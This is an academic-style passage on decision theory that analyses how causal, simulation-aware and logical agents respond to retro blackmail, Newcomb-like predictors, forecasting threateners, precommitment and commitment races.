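The causal agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe treats the researcher's instance as a separate program and never considers that it might be that instance. If the researcher forecasts by running the original code, the simulated program has the same evidence, reasons the same way and also assumes it is the original. But its choice about the patch has an ordinary causal effect, because the researcher watches what it does and then releases or withholds the virus. A causal agent that takes seriously the possibility that it is the simulated program may therefore have a reason to install the patch, without claiming any influence over the past.

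### Newcomb's problem from inside the prediction

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend taking one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. According to FQxI's *Outside the Box*, several researchers proposed it independently, including Radford Neal, author of *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

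Aaronson points out that a person can base the choice of boxes on anything. For example, someone might count the letters in a few words connected with a summer camp they remember, and take one box because the total is odd. A predictor who still gets the answer right must be able to predict everything else about that person. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the person. The person deciding therefore can't know whether they are in front of the real boxes or in the simulation.

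Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, compare the payoffs for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so one-boxing is better by $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

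Aaronson's agent still reasons causally, because it supposes that its choice controls either the prediction or the act, without knowing which, whereas a logical agent supposes that its choice sets both.

### What the patch is worth to an agent that might be the run

Cooper and colleagues do not discuss blackmail, but their method extends to it. Suppose the researcher runs the original code until the program has decided about the patch, then works out the rest himself. Any agent that later meets the virus knows that it is the real one, so it pays if it is unpatched, and the possible losses are still $0, $100 million and $150 million. When deciding about the patch, the agent knows when the researcher decides but is unsure whether it is real or simulated. Let *s* be its credence that it is simulated, and assume for now that the simulated agent's goal is for the real agent to keep its money.

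With the other instance's choice held fixed, installing the patch gains, in millions of dollars:

| | If the agent is the run | If the agent is the original | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other instance leaves the patch out | 100 | −50 | 150*s* − 50 |
| The other instance installs the patch | 150 | 0 | 150*s* |

In the top row, if the run patches itself, it stops the virus and the unpatched original avoids paying $100 million. If the original patches itself, it is too late to prevent the release, and the original suffers the full damage instead of paying. In the bottom row, if the run doesn't patch itself, the virus is released and the patched original refuses to pay, which costs it $150 million. If the run has patched itself, there is no virus and the original's choice makes no difference.

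So if the agent expects the other instance to leave the patch out, it should install the patch when *s* is above 1/3. If it expects the other instance to patch itself, it should install the patch at any *s* above zero. At an *s* of 1/2, patching looks better by $25 million in the first case and $75 million in the second. The agent would now spend almost $25 million to get the patch, though it would previously have spent $49 million to avoid it.

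When *s* is below 1/3, the result depends on what the agent expects to do. At an *s* of 0.2, patching looks $20 million worse to an agent that expects not to patch and $30 million better to one that expects to patch, so both expectations are self-fulfilling.

The researcher might instead run the code to the end and show the simulated agent a fake virus. An unpatched agent that sees a virus then has the same doubt about whether it is in the simulation. If it expects the other instance to pay, refusing saves $100 million in the simulation and costs $50 million in reality, so it should again refuse if its credence that it is simulated exceeds 1/3. If the agent is one that pays, both instances will see a virus, so the natural credence is 1/2 and the agent should refuse. An agent that expects to refuse can conclude that it must be in the simulation, since the researcher would never release a real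 virus against it.

In this version, a causal agent refuses without any patch. Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent that selects whole policies acts "as if it can't tell" a real virus from the blackmailer's prediction. Here the causal agent really can't tell, and it refuses even though it picks the best act after each observation.

### Credences and stable policies

Cooper and colleagues examine how generally this works using a model in which an agent chooses a policy, which may leave the act to chance. The model also contains *dependants*, such as a predictor or a twin, whose policies are determined by the agent's through a dependence function. An exact copy is a dependant whose policy always matches the agent's. In each state, one dependant draws an act from its policy, and that act leads to the next state, until the process ends and the agent receives its payoff.

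They score a policy in advance by its average payoff when every dependant responds to it. This is an evidential standard, which a causal agent need not share. If Newcomb's predictor worked from the agent's genes, a causal agent choosing a policy at any time after its birth would still prefer to take both boxes. In retro blackmail, the evidential and causal standards agree only if the agent's policy is chosen before anyone writes the original code.

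A theory of self-locating belief specifies how confident the agent should be that it is in each state. Suppose a Newcomb predictor tosses a fair coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads, which makes her right 75% of the time. Two theories, halfing and thirding, give different credences in this case. *Halfing* keeps the credence in each result of the toss at 1/2, since the agent would face the boxes either way. It splits the credence in tails equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the agent is 1/4 confident that it is the simulation. *Thirding* makes the credence in each state proportional to the number of times it is expected to occur. The real agent on heads, the real agent on tails and the simulation each occur half the time, so each gets 1/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes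 once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking.

Cooper and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it might produce has the best causal effects for an agent that expects to follow the policy everywhere else. When all the dependants are exact copies, under Thirding (also called SIA) a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise its score as judged in advance. The policy with the highest score is therefore ratifiable, because no shift improves it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in 1997, and Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* gives a related result for updateless agents.

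Halfing offers no such guarantee. Suppose the researcher runs the agent with probability 22% and otherwise guesses at random, which makes him right 61% of the time. Patched agents lose $58.5 million on average and unpatched agents lose $61 million, so patching is the slightly better policy when judged in advance. For an agent that expects to patch itself, patching saves $150 million if the agent is in the run and costs an average of $25 million if the researcher is guessing. Under Thirding, the agent is 18% confident that it is in the run and 64% confident that the researcher is guessing, so patching looks better by about $11 million. Under Halfing, these probabilities are 11% and 78%, and patching looks $3 million worse, so a causal agent that reasons by Halfing would abandon the better policy.

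Even with Thirding, an agent can settle on a stable policy that is far from the best. If the researcher runs the agent 30% of the time, he is right 65% of the time, and patched agents lose $12.5 million less on average than unpatched ones. But patching still looks about $2 million worse to an agent that expects to leave the patch out.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the worst possible policy is stable. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who decides twice with no memory of the first decision. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, Dorothea can think of each of Theodora's decisions as the result of three simulations of Dorothea. Theodora does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. Thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. Her stable policies are to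 always defect, to cooperate about 36% of the time and to cooperate about 88% of the time. Judged in advance, the 88% policy scores highest and the 36% policy scores lowest.

Constant defection is stable because a single simulation that cooperates can't change the majority. A blackmailer could exploit this. Suppose the researcher runs the agent three times and forecasts whatever most of the runs do. The agent is now 3/4 confident that it is one of the runs. But if it expects every other instance not to install the patch, installing it changes nothing if the agent is a run and costs $50 million if it is real, so patching looks $12.5 million worse on average. The threshold of 1/3 applies only when a single run determines the forecast. A logical agent would still install the patch, because it chooses as if it were deciding for all three runs at once.

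### Forecasts that contain no copy

Many forecasts depend on the agent in ways that no set of simulations can reproduce exactly. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the function is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and some sequence of stable policies for the approximations approaches the best policies for the original problem. If the function is differentiable (it has a well-defined slope everywhere), a simulation model can match it near whatever policy the agent expects to follow. This makes the best policy stable, because the test for stability involves only small changes.

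The last approach, Generalised Generalised Thirding, drops the simulations and works directly with the slopes. Each dependant gets a translation rule, which specifies what the dependant would do if the agent were choosing in its place, and a weight, which measures how fast the dependant's policy moves in that direction as the agent's policy changes. The agent's credence that it occupies a dependant's place is proportional to the weight times the expected number of times the dependant acts. If the dependence function is differentiable, the stable policies are again those that no small shift would improve, so they include the policy that is best when judged in advance.

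A researcher might forecast by studying the agent's code without running it and be right 90% of the time. If the agent patches itself with probability *p*, he forecasts "patched" with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. One permissible choice of weights is 1 for the forecast and 1 for the agent, which gives the agent a credence of 1/2 that it occupies the place of the forecast. From that place, choosing the patch raises the probability of a "patched" forecast from 10% to 90%. If the agent expects to leave the patch out, this increase is worth $80 million in the place of the forecast, while patching costs an average of $45 million in reality. With each case weighted by 1/2, patching has an expected advantage of $17.5 million. If the agent expects to install the patch, the advantage is $57.5 million, so only patching is stable.

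The credence of 1/2 is partly conventional. We could also model this researcher as running the agent 80% of the time and guessing otherwise, and Thirding would then give a credence of about 44%. Cooper and colleagues note that every such problem allows infinitely many choices of weight. All of them lead to the same stable policies, which is reassuring about the policies but makes the credences look more like a method of calculation than beliefs about where the agent is. As one justification, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. But a causal decision theorist who is sure that she isn't a page of notes has no obvious reason to accept this.

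The method also has limits that no choice of credences can remove. When a dependence function jumps, the best policy can be unstable under every theory that meets two modest conditions: it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a state that can't occur. Cooper and colleagues also have to assume that dependants randomise independently each time they act.

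A blackmailer who has the agent's code might create such a jump. Suppose he reads off the exact probability that the agent will patch itself and releases the virus only if that probability is below 5%. If the agent is certain not to patch itself, raising the probability to 1% wouldn't change his decision. No small change helps, so leaving the patch out is stable, even though raising the probability to 5% would save the agent $100 million.

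### Whose money the simulation cares about

All these calculations assume that an agent inside the simulation wants the original to keep its money. Aaronson states this assumption when a reader raises the possibility of a simulated world, saying that the simulated person's goal is still to maximise what the real person earns. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that the theory may fail on this point, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent this way.

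A run that cares only about its own future has no reason to stop the virus, particularly if the researcher will delete the run once he has his answer. An agent with such preferences leaves the patch out whatever *s* is, because patching gains nothing in the run and may cost $50 million in reality. Partial concern for the original may be enough to make the agent patch. If *s* is 1/2, an agent that expects the other instance to leave the patch out will install it if, as the run, it values the original's money more than half as much as the original does. The *anthropic decision theory tech report*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues more generally that agents of this kind reach different decisions depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

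Whether a simulated run of a program has the same goal as the original depends on how that goal is written. They have the same goal if it is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, but not if it is to increase whatever reward the program itself receives. The simulation argument works for the stock-trading agent in retro blackmail if its goal is of the first kind, but it doesn't show that every causal agent should install the patch.

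### Whether anyone is in the run

Aaronson's readers doubted that a predictor needs a full copy of the person. One pointed out that the predictor only has to foresee the choice of box, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson repeated that the choice could depend on any memory the person liked, but another reader replied that people have limited powers of computation and can't base a choice on just any part of their experience. Another question is whether a simulation would be conscious. A researcher interviewed by FQxI says it is widely believed that a good enough simulation of a brain has experiences indistinguishable from the original's, but not everyone believes this.

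These doubts matter less when the target is a program and the researcher runs its actual code, because the run then contains the same reasoner as the original. If the program assigns a credence of 1/2 to being the run, it does so in both the run and the original, and it installs the patch in both, whether or not either instance is conscious.

The researcher needs to keep the run from finding out that it is a simulation. A causal agent that knew it was the run, and cared about the original's money, would patch itself at once, because that would stop the virus and cost nothing. The original could then know that it was real, leave out the patch and still escape the threat. So the researcher has to make the run's inputs convincing, perhaps by forging messages from the agent's bank. But the better the forgery, the less the original can rely on genuine messages to show that it isn't the run.

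### A researcher who only reads

The researcher can avoid this difficulty by recognising that the code implements CDT and predicting the choice from the payoffs, without running the code. One of Aaronson's readers described a similar shortcut in Newcomb's problem. If the simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

An agent that is unsure of the researcher's method can still have enough reason to install the patch. Suppose it thinks he will run its code with probability *m* and will otherwise forecast correctly by reading the code. Under Thirding, its credence that it is the run is *m*/(1 + *m*), which is above 1/3 when *m* is above 1/2. Only patching is stable in that case. When *m* is below 1/2, leaving the patch out is stable too.

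A researcher who wants to exploit causal agents therefore does better if they believe that he only reads their code and doesn't run it. An agent that is sure of this is sure that it is the original, so ordinary CDT recommends leaving the patch out, however accurate his forecasts are. Generalised Generalised Thirding would still recommend installing the patch, but only by giving the agent some credence that it is in the position of a forecast, even though nothing is running in that forecast. A causal decision theorist will ask why she should adopt that credence, unless she already accepts that the forecast's dependence on the code should guide the choice.

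## Cases that separate timing from dependence

In retro blackmail, the researcher decides after the agent has had its chance to rewrite itself, and he bases his decision on code that the rewrite can't alter. We can vary these features one at a time to find out which makes a causal agent leave the patch out. In every case, paying costs the agent $100 million, and refusing once the virus is loose costs it $150 million. The threatener never runs the agent's code, so the agent knows that it isn't a simulation.

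### Five threateners

All five cases take place on the same morning. The agent can rewrite itself at 7:00, and it might face any of these people:

- The *inspector* reads the rewritten code at 8:00 and decides at 9:00 whether to release the virus.
- The *early forecaster* reads the original code at 6:00 and forecasts what the agent will become. If he expects payment, he sets a timer at 6:30 that will release the virus, and nobody can stop it.
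- The *archivist* saves a copy of the original code at 6:00, makes his forecast from that copy and decides at 9:00. This is retro blackmail.
- The *unconditional threatener* sets the same timer at 6:30 without looking at any code.
- The *statistician* decides at 9:00 from records of whether similar agents paid. The records were complete by 6:00.

The two forecasters sometimes make mistakes, but they are right often enough that patched agents do better on average. The table shows what a causal agent does about the patch at 7:00. It also shows how Son-of-CDT (if the causal agent wrote it at 7:00) and a logical agent that selects whole policies each respond to a demand.

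| Threatener | Decides at | Decides from | Causal agent | Son-of-CDT | Logical agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 9:00 | Rewritten code | Installs the patch | Refuses | Refuses |
| Early forecaster | 6:30 | Forecast from original code | Leaves it out and pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Archivist | 9:00 | Forecast from original code | Leaves it out and pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Unconditional threatener | 6:30 | Nothing about the agent | Leaves it out and pays | Pays | Pays |
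| Statistician | 9:00 | Records of similar agents | Leaves it out and pays | Pays | Refuses if its own procedure probably produced enough of the records |

### Same hour, different evidence

The inspector and the archivist both decide at 9:00, but the causal agent installs the patch only against the inspector. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a matching pair of cases in Newcomb's problem, both with a prediction made at 9:00. A causal agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 thinks it can affect the prediction if it is based on an 8:00 scan of the agent's code, but not if it is based on a 6:00 scan. In both cases, the predictor foresees the rewrite and expects to meet the same program at 9:00.

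Against the inspector, the causal agent estimates that the patch would save $100 million, while against the archivist it sees only a possible loss.

Even against the inspector, the patch works only if the agent can't remove it. Once the inspector has read the code, a causal agent would see no further use for the patch and some risk in keeping it. Arbital describes a causal agent in a similar position. Before Newcomb's predictor arrives, the agent pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 box behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it pays another $100 to do so. If the inspector foresaw that the agent would remove its patch at 8:30, he would release the virus.

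### Same hour, different dependence

The early forecaster and the unconditional threatener both set their timers at 6:30. A causal agent treats them alike, because its rewrite affects neither timer. A logical agent refuses to pay the forecaster, because he would not have set his timer if he had foreseen that the agent's procedure would lead to refusal. It pays the unconditional threatener, because he would have set his timer anyway.

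Arbital compares a program that cooperates with every opponent to a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. A logical agent defects against such a program because its choice doesn't affect what the program does. For the same reason, the agent pays a threatener whose timer would have run whatever the agent was like.

Once the virus is loose, the agent may not know who set the timer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting payment. Their functional agent refuses him even after it receives his letter and knows that he made a mistake. With the virus's stakes, these mistakes would cost an agent that always refuses $135,000 on average, compared with $100 million for one that always pays.

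Suppose that one threatener in ten is unconditional, the rest are forecasters who make mistakes at this rate, and the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that refuses loses about $15 million on average, so refusing is still the better policy. Yet more than 99% of the viruses it sees come from unconditional threateners, and refusing them saves nothing. If the agent could tell the two apart, it would pay the unconditional ones, so a forecaster would have a reason not to look at the code.

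### Records of similar agents

Suppose the statistician has records of 1,000 agents and releases the virus if more than 60% of them paid. Some of these agents ran the threatened agent's own procedure in the same situation, and all the others paid. If 700 ran the procedure and it refuses, only 30% paid, and the statistician doesn't release the virus. If only 300 ran it, 70% still paid, and the statistician releases the virus anyway. The records depend on the procedure in both cases, but in the second they don't depend on it enough to change the statistician's decision. Refusing prevents the release only if at least 400 of the agents ran the procedure.

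The agent will rarely know this number. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* notes that people usually have only probabilistic knowledge of what algorithms others are running, and that a logical agent should weigh these probabilities properly. Let *c* be the agent's probability that enough of the recorded agents shared its procedure. The agent expects to lose $150(1 − *c*) million if it refuses and loses $100 million if it pays, so it should refuse when *c* is above 1/3.

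A causal agent reasons that the records were complete before the rewrite, so nothing it does will change them. Arbital's rule for Son-of-CDT gives the same answer, because the records are not causally downstream of the rewrite. The answer would change if the records covered copies of the successor made after 7:00. The successor would then treat its copies' choices as under its control and refuse, if there were enough copies to matter.

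### A snapshot taken just before the rewrite

Another reader suggested that the successor would care about other people's decisions only if they depend causally on the physical event of rewriting, correcting the commenter who thought it would care about any decision made after the rewrite. The reader imagined observers who take a snapshot of the agent just before it rewrites itself and can work out from the snapshot what it will do. The successor treats such an observer differently depending on whether he responds to events the successor causes or to identical conclusions he drew from the snapshot.

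The first commenter accepted the correction and said the simpler version was easier for a novice to read. The reader was less sure and called the claim an intuition about what a CDT agent cares about, not a technical result. Soares and Fallenstein's analysis of retro blackmail supports the claim.

With the snapshot, we can keep the observer's knowledge the same and change only how he uses it. Suppose the archivist makes his forecast from the saved copy and then looks at the running program at 8:00. The rewrite has a causal effect on his decision only if he would change that decision on finding that the program differed from his forecast. If he would, the causal agent installs the patch, as it would against the inspector, but if he would trust the snapshot over what he saw, the agent leaves the patch out.

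If the predictor's forecasts are perfect, he never finds a difference between what he forecast and what the agent does. The causal agent installs the patch if it knows that finding a difference would change his mind, and doesn't install it if it knows that it wouldn't. Either way, he sees what he expected. The agent's choice therefore depends on how he would react to something that never happens. A causal theorist can accept this, since a locked door can deter a burglar who never tries the handle. A logical agent installs the patch in both cases if someone offers it, because the forecast depends on its procedure whether or not he looks.

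### Not knowing whether anyone will look

The agent may be unsure whether it faces the inspector or the archivist. Let *r* be the probability that the threatener will inspect the rewritten code, and suppose he will otherwise rely on a forecast that there is no patch. The causal agent's expected losses, in millions of dollars, are then:

- Patch: *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × 150 = 150(1 − *r*)
- No patch: 100

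When *r*, the probability of inspection, is exactly 1/3, the agent expects to lose $100 million with or without the patch. Above 1/3, CDT recommends installing the patch, even though the threatener may already have a forecast that the patch can't change.

If the forecast might instead be "patched", with probability *q*, the patch is better when 100*r* is greater than 50(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.9, *r* needs to be only about 5%. Larger threats require a higher *r*. If the virus would cost the agent $500 million, with the demand still at $100 million and *q* at zero, the agent would patch itself only if *r* were above 80%.

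At the original stakes, the threshold is 1/3, the same as for *c* in the statistician's case, because the calculation has the same form. But a causal agent needs a high enough chance that its rewrite will reach the threatener, while a logical agent needs a high enough chance that the threatener's evidence depends on its procedure.

### When the choice is evidence about who moves first

So far, *r* has stayed the same whatever the agent intends to do. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case in which *r* varies with the agent's intention. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has either already filled the opaque box based on his prediction or will wait until the agent has chosen, then put in the million if the agent took only that box. In such cases, he moves before the agent about half the time.

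There is also a Metapredictor with an excellent record of predicting both the agent and the predictor. She tells the agent that either it will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or it will take only the opaque box and the predictor has already moved.

Let *r* now be the agent's probability that the predictor will wait and watch. One-boxing gains the agent $999,000 if he waits and costs $1,000 if he has already moved, so its expected advantage is $1,000,000 × *r* − $1,000. Without the Metapredictor, *r* would be 1/2, and a causal agent would take one box because the expected advantage would be $499,000.

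Her announcement makes *r* depend on the agent's own plans. If the agent expects to take both boxes, it concludes that the predictor will move after seeing its choice, so it should take only one. If it expects to take one box, it concludes that the predictor has already moved, so it should take both. Bostrom describes this reasoning as going on forever. An agent that simply takes the opaque box gets the million.

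The agent's reasoning goes in a circle only if it is very confident in the Metapredictor. If the agent expects to take one box but thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the Metapredictor is wrong and the predictor is still waiting, one-boxing remains the better choice and the agent can stop reasoning there.

Bostrom's late predictor matters to a causal agent because he observes the choice and acts on it. If he still acted after the choice but relied on an earlier forecast, the agent would take both boxes whatever the Metapredictor said. He would then be like the archivist, who decides after the rewrite but is not influenced by it.

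A similar announcement would make a blackmailed causal agent's preference depend on what it expects itself to do. Suppose a reliable informant tells it that either it will install the patch and the threatener will use the saved copy, or it will leave the patch out and he will inspect the new code. If the agent expects to leave the patch out, installing it seems to save $100 million. If it expects to install the patch and the threatener's forecasts are 90% accurate, the patch seems to cost $5 million. The two options look equally good only when the agent is about 95% sure that it will install the patch.

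Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) shows that such instability can waste an agent's time as well as confuse it. In one example, a man is walking between two cities and believes that Death has gone to whichever one Death predicted he would reach. As he approaches one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He spends hours walking back and forth in the desert, though he would have been better off going straight to either city. If he could bind himself to a destination, he would. An agent that could keep installing and removing its patch might waste time in the same way, and a patch it couldn't remove would prevent this.

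### Publishing the rewritten code

In the simpler case without an informant, the agent itself may be able to raise *r*. Suppose it installs the patch at 7:00 and publishes the new code at 7:30. If the archivist reads the code before 9:00 and lets it change his decision, he becomes an inspector. The rewrite then causally affects whether he releases the virus, first through the published code and then through what he believes.

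CDT recommends publishing if it is likely enough to work. If there is an 80% chance that the archivist will read and believe the new code, and he otherwise expects no patch, patching and publishing has an expected cost of $30 million, while doing neither costs $100 million. The causal agent would therefore pay up to $70 million to be able to publish.

The agent has to consider patching and publishing together, because the patch alone still looks harmful and publishing unpatched code only confirms that the agent will pay. The archivist must also believe that the published program is the one running, since otherwise the agent could publish a program that refuses while running one that pays.

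Publishing code also differs from revealing what it does when it runs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code before a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot chooses before the opponent prints an answer, so the answer has no causal effect on FairBot's choice, but no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

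A program that still follows CDT when it prints its answer will defect, so FairBot will not cooperate with it. A causal agent can benefit from having its code read only if it has rewritten itself first.

A logical agent has less need to publish, but may still benefit from it. If the archivist's forecasts are 90% accurate, an agent that refuses loses an average of $15 million to his mistakes, and would pay up to that amount to publish if publishing were certain to correct them.

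Publishing does not help against the early forecaster, because by 7:30 nobody can stop his timer. The causal agent omits the patch against both him and the archivist, but before 9:00 it can still look for a way to influence the archivist. An early, irrevocable commitment would remove that opportunity, as would the archivist's refusal to read anything new.

### Committing at the earliest possible time

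Instead of publishing, an agent could act as though it had committed itself before anyone read its code. *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?* proposed this, and eventually moved the imagined commitment back to before the universe began. The rule then recommends refusing both the early forecaster and the archivist, as the logical agent does. Also like the logical agent, it recommends paying the unconditional threatener, because no commitment could prevent a threat he would make to any agent.

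Meacham offers a philosophical counterpart called committal decision theory. It evaluates a complete strategy, which specifies what to do in every decision problem, using the agent's initial beliefs and values:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over the ways *w* the world might be. *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the initial credence it gives to *w* on the supposition, causal or evidential, that it follows *S*. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes, without having had to make a commitment.

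Using earlier beliefs isn't enough to make the causal version refuse the archivist. Meacham points out that a causal agent able to bind itself still takes both boxes if the predictor made her prediction before it was born. The archivist's copy poses the same problem. Meacham suggests that the initial credences might be those an agent should have with no evidence. This would change what the agent thinks it knows without changing what its strategy causes.

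The imagined commitment also has to come from an agent with particular goals. A commenter on the online post observed that the rule gives different results depending on when the agent commits. Someone whose commitment dates from yesterday can favour themselves over a copy made two days ago, but not over one made this morning, because yesterday they didn't know which of the two they would be. Moving the commitment back to a time of complete ignorance would make the agent impartial towards everyone.

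An impartial agent would not refuse blackmail. It would count a $100 million payment as no loss overall, because the researcher gains what the agent loses. It would count a refusal after the virus is loose as a $300 million loss, because each side loses $150 million. If the researcher's forecasts were perfect, the agent would be indifferent between refusing and paying, but any chance of a mistake would make paying better. The rule supports refusal only if the imagined early agent already cares specifically about the trading program's money.

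Actual commitments raise practical problems too. *Is CDT with precommitment enough* argues that true commitments are often impossible, that they can't change in response to unexpected information, and that the power to make them could lead to ruinous races in bargaining. An agent that had committed to refusing everyone would lose an extra $50 million if its threatener turned out to be unconditional. An agent that only acts *as if* it had made the best early commitment can avoid this loss if the imagined commitment distinguishes between kinds of threatener.

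Soares based his objection to the rule on an example of AIs built by alien species that had never exchanged a signal. The writer had suggested a case in which two AIs have the same instructions for building an agent. One takes its copy to another galaxy, the other keeps its copy on Earth, and each builds the agent. But someone wrote those instructions before the AIs separated, so an early enough commitment would have influenced both agents.

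Soares's example can be turned into a threat. Suppose an AI in one region predicts what kinds of program distant civilisations are likely to build and which of them would pay, then commits to threatening those that would. An agent from another region that later meets this AI has made no earlier commitment that would have influenced the prediction. It pays if it follows the earliest-commitment rule, but a logical agent refuses if it thinks the prediction depended closely enough on a procedure like its own.

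This may be hard to show, since nobody has a rule for weighing connections between reasoners who are merely similar. According to a guess in the post, the logical connection between any two living humans playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is negligible. The archivist's copy gives an agent much better evidence of dependence than general similarity does, and the earliest-commitment rule and the logical theories both recommend refusing him.

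## Threateners who can choose whether to forecast

A logical agent refuses to pay a threatener who would have left it alone if he had foreseen a refusal, but it pays one who would have threatened it anyway. The threateners so far have followed fixed rules, but a real one could choose his rule. If he knows that the agent pays threateners who ignore their forecasts, he has a reason to ignore his.

### What a forecast is worth

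Soares and Fallenstein stipulate the researcher's rule and don't work out what it earns him, but their payoffs are enough to do the sums. He gains $100 million if a target pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. Suppose he can release a similar virus against each of many targets, and a fraction *p* of them would pay anyone who threatened them. His expected gain per target, in millions of dollars, is:

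- If he forecasts perfectly and threatens only those who will pay: 100*p*
- If he threatens everyone: 100*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 250*p* − 150

Threatening everyone makes money only if more than 60% of targets pay, the same threshold as for a single release. If half of them pay, the threatener loses an average of $25 million per target by threatening everyone, but gains $50 million by forecasting and threatening only those who will pay. If 90% pay, he gains $75 million by threatening everyone and $90 million by forecasting. The difference is $150(1 − *p*) million per target, where *p* is the fraction who pay. This is the loss he avoids by leaving refusers alone, so forecasting is never worse as long as it is free and the targets stay as they are.

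A forecast is worth little to a threatener when nearly every target pays. If 98% of targets pay, a perfect forecast saves him $3 million per target, so he won't make one if studying the code costs more than that.

He may also stop acting on imperfect forecasts. Suppose he correctly predicts 90% of payers and 90% of refusers. If 98% of targets pay, about 84% of those he expects to refuse would in fact pay, so threatening them is still profitable on average, as it is whenever more than about 93% of targets pay. A threatener who only wants money then threatens everyone, even though his forecasts are fairly accurate, and a lone refuser's policy doesn't protect it. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher is very risk-averse, so he would keep sparing predicted refusers until an even larger share of targets paid.

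### Ignoring the forecast to change the targets

If targets adjust to the threatener's rule, ignoring the forecast can be worth more than using it. The table gives his gain and then the target's, in millions of dollars, when forecasts are perfect:

| Threatener's rule | Target refuses everyone | Target pays everyone | Target pays only those who ignore forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens only if he forecasts payment | 0, 0 | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |
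| Threatens whatever he forecasts | −150, −150 | 100, −100 | 100, −100 |

Ignoring the forecast leaves a threatener $150 million worse off if the target always refuses, and makes no difference if the target always pays. The right-hand column shows the results against a logical agent that can tell which kind of threatener it faces. A threatener who uses his forecast gets nothing from this agent, while one who ignores his forecast gets $100 million.

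A causal threatener would give up forecasting if the target was going to observe his rule and respond to it. He would keep forecasting if the target had already decided whether to refuse or pay by predicting which rule he would choose, because ignoring the forecast could then gain him nothing and might cost him $150 million. The causal agent reasons the same way when it leaves out the patch. A threatener who followed a logical theory might give up forecasting even in this case, since the target's prediction depends on his procedure. Anyone who thinks the agent should install the patch because the researcher will foresee it has to accept that the researcher can reason similarly about agents that foresee him.

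The target often won't know which kind of threatener it faces. Refusing everyone is better only if the fraction *u* who ignore forecasts is below two thirds, the threshold already found for unconditional threateners. Refusing costs an average of $75 million when half of threateners ignore forecasts and $120 million when 80% do.

Behaviour on either side of this threshold tends to sustain itself. Suppose threateners gradually copy whichever rule earns more, and targets choose whichever policy costs them less. If half the threateners ignore forecasts at the start, targets refuse, those threateners lose $150 million each time, and ignoring forecasts dies out. If 80% ignore forecasts at the start, targets pay, and every threatener gains $100 million whether or not he forecasts. Forecasting then regains its advantage only if some targets refuse whatever happens. If 5% do, forecasters gain $95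 million per target and the others $87.5 million, so forecasting should spread unless it costs more than $7.5 million per forecast.

Threateners can also avoid the threshold by asking for less. Targets that can't tell the two kinds of threatener apart will pay any demand below $150 million × *u*. If half of threateners ignore forecasts, these targets refuse to pay $100 million but would pay $74 million. The lower demand makes ignoring forecasts riskier, because a threatener who asks for $74 million profits only if more than about 67% of targets pay.

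### Refusing to look at the rewrite

A threatener can exploit a causal agent and still use his forecast, as long as he refuses to look at the rewritten code. The agent installs the patch against an inspector, who reads that code, but not against an archivist, who relies only on the forecast. The threatener therefore gains by turning down free and better evidence about the program he is going to threaten.

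The agent has to believe that the threatener won't look, since a high enough chance of an inspection would lead it to install the patch. He might therefore hand control of the virus to a machine that holds only the original code and accepts no further input, and make sure the agent knows this before it decides whether to install the patch.

None of this works on a logical agent. To get money from it, the threatener would have to ignore the forecast as well, which would leave him without the warning he can keep against a causal agent, that of a refusal that costs him $150 million.

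Targets can use ignorance too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and they crash if neither does. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no sensible option but to swerve. If the other driver is wearing a blindfold, throwing away the wheel gains nothing and may kill them both. Similarly, an agent that can't find out whether a threatener has ignored his forecast can't single him out for payment. The threatener then has no reason to ignore it, unless so many other threateners ignore their forecasts that the agent pays everyone.

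### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a more general contest of this kind. The agents it considers choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone's malice produced them. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to believable threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does.

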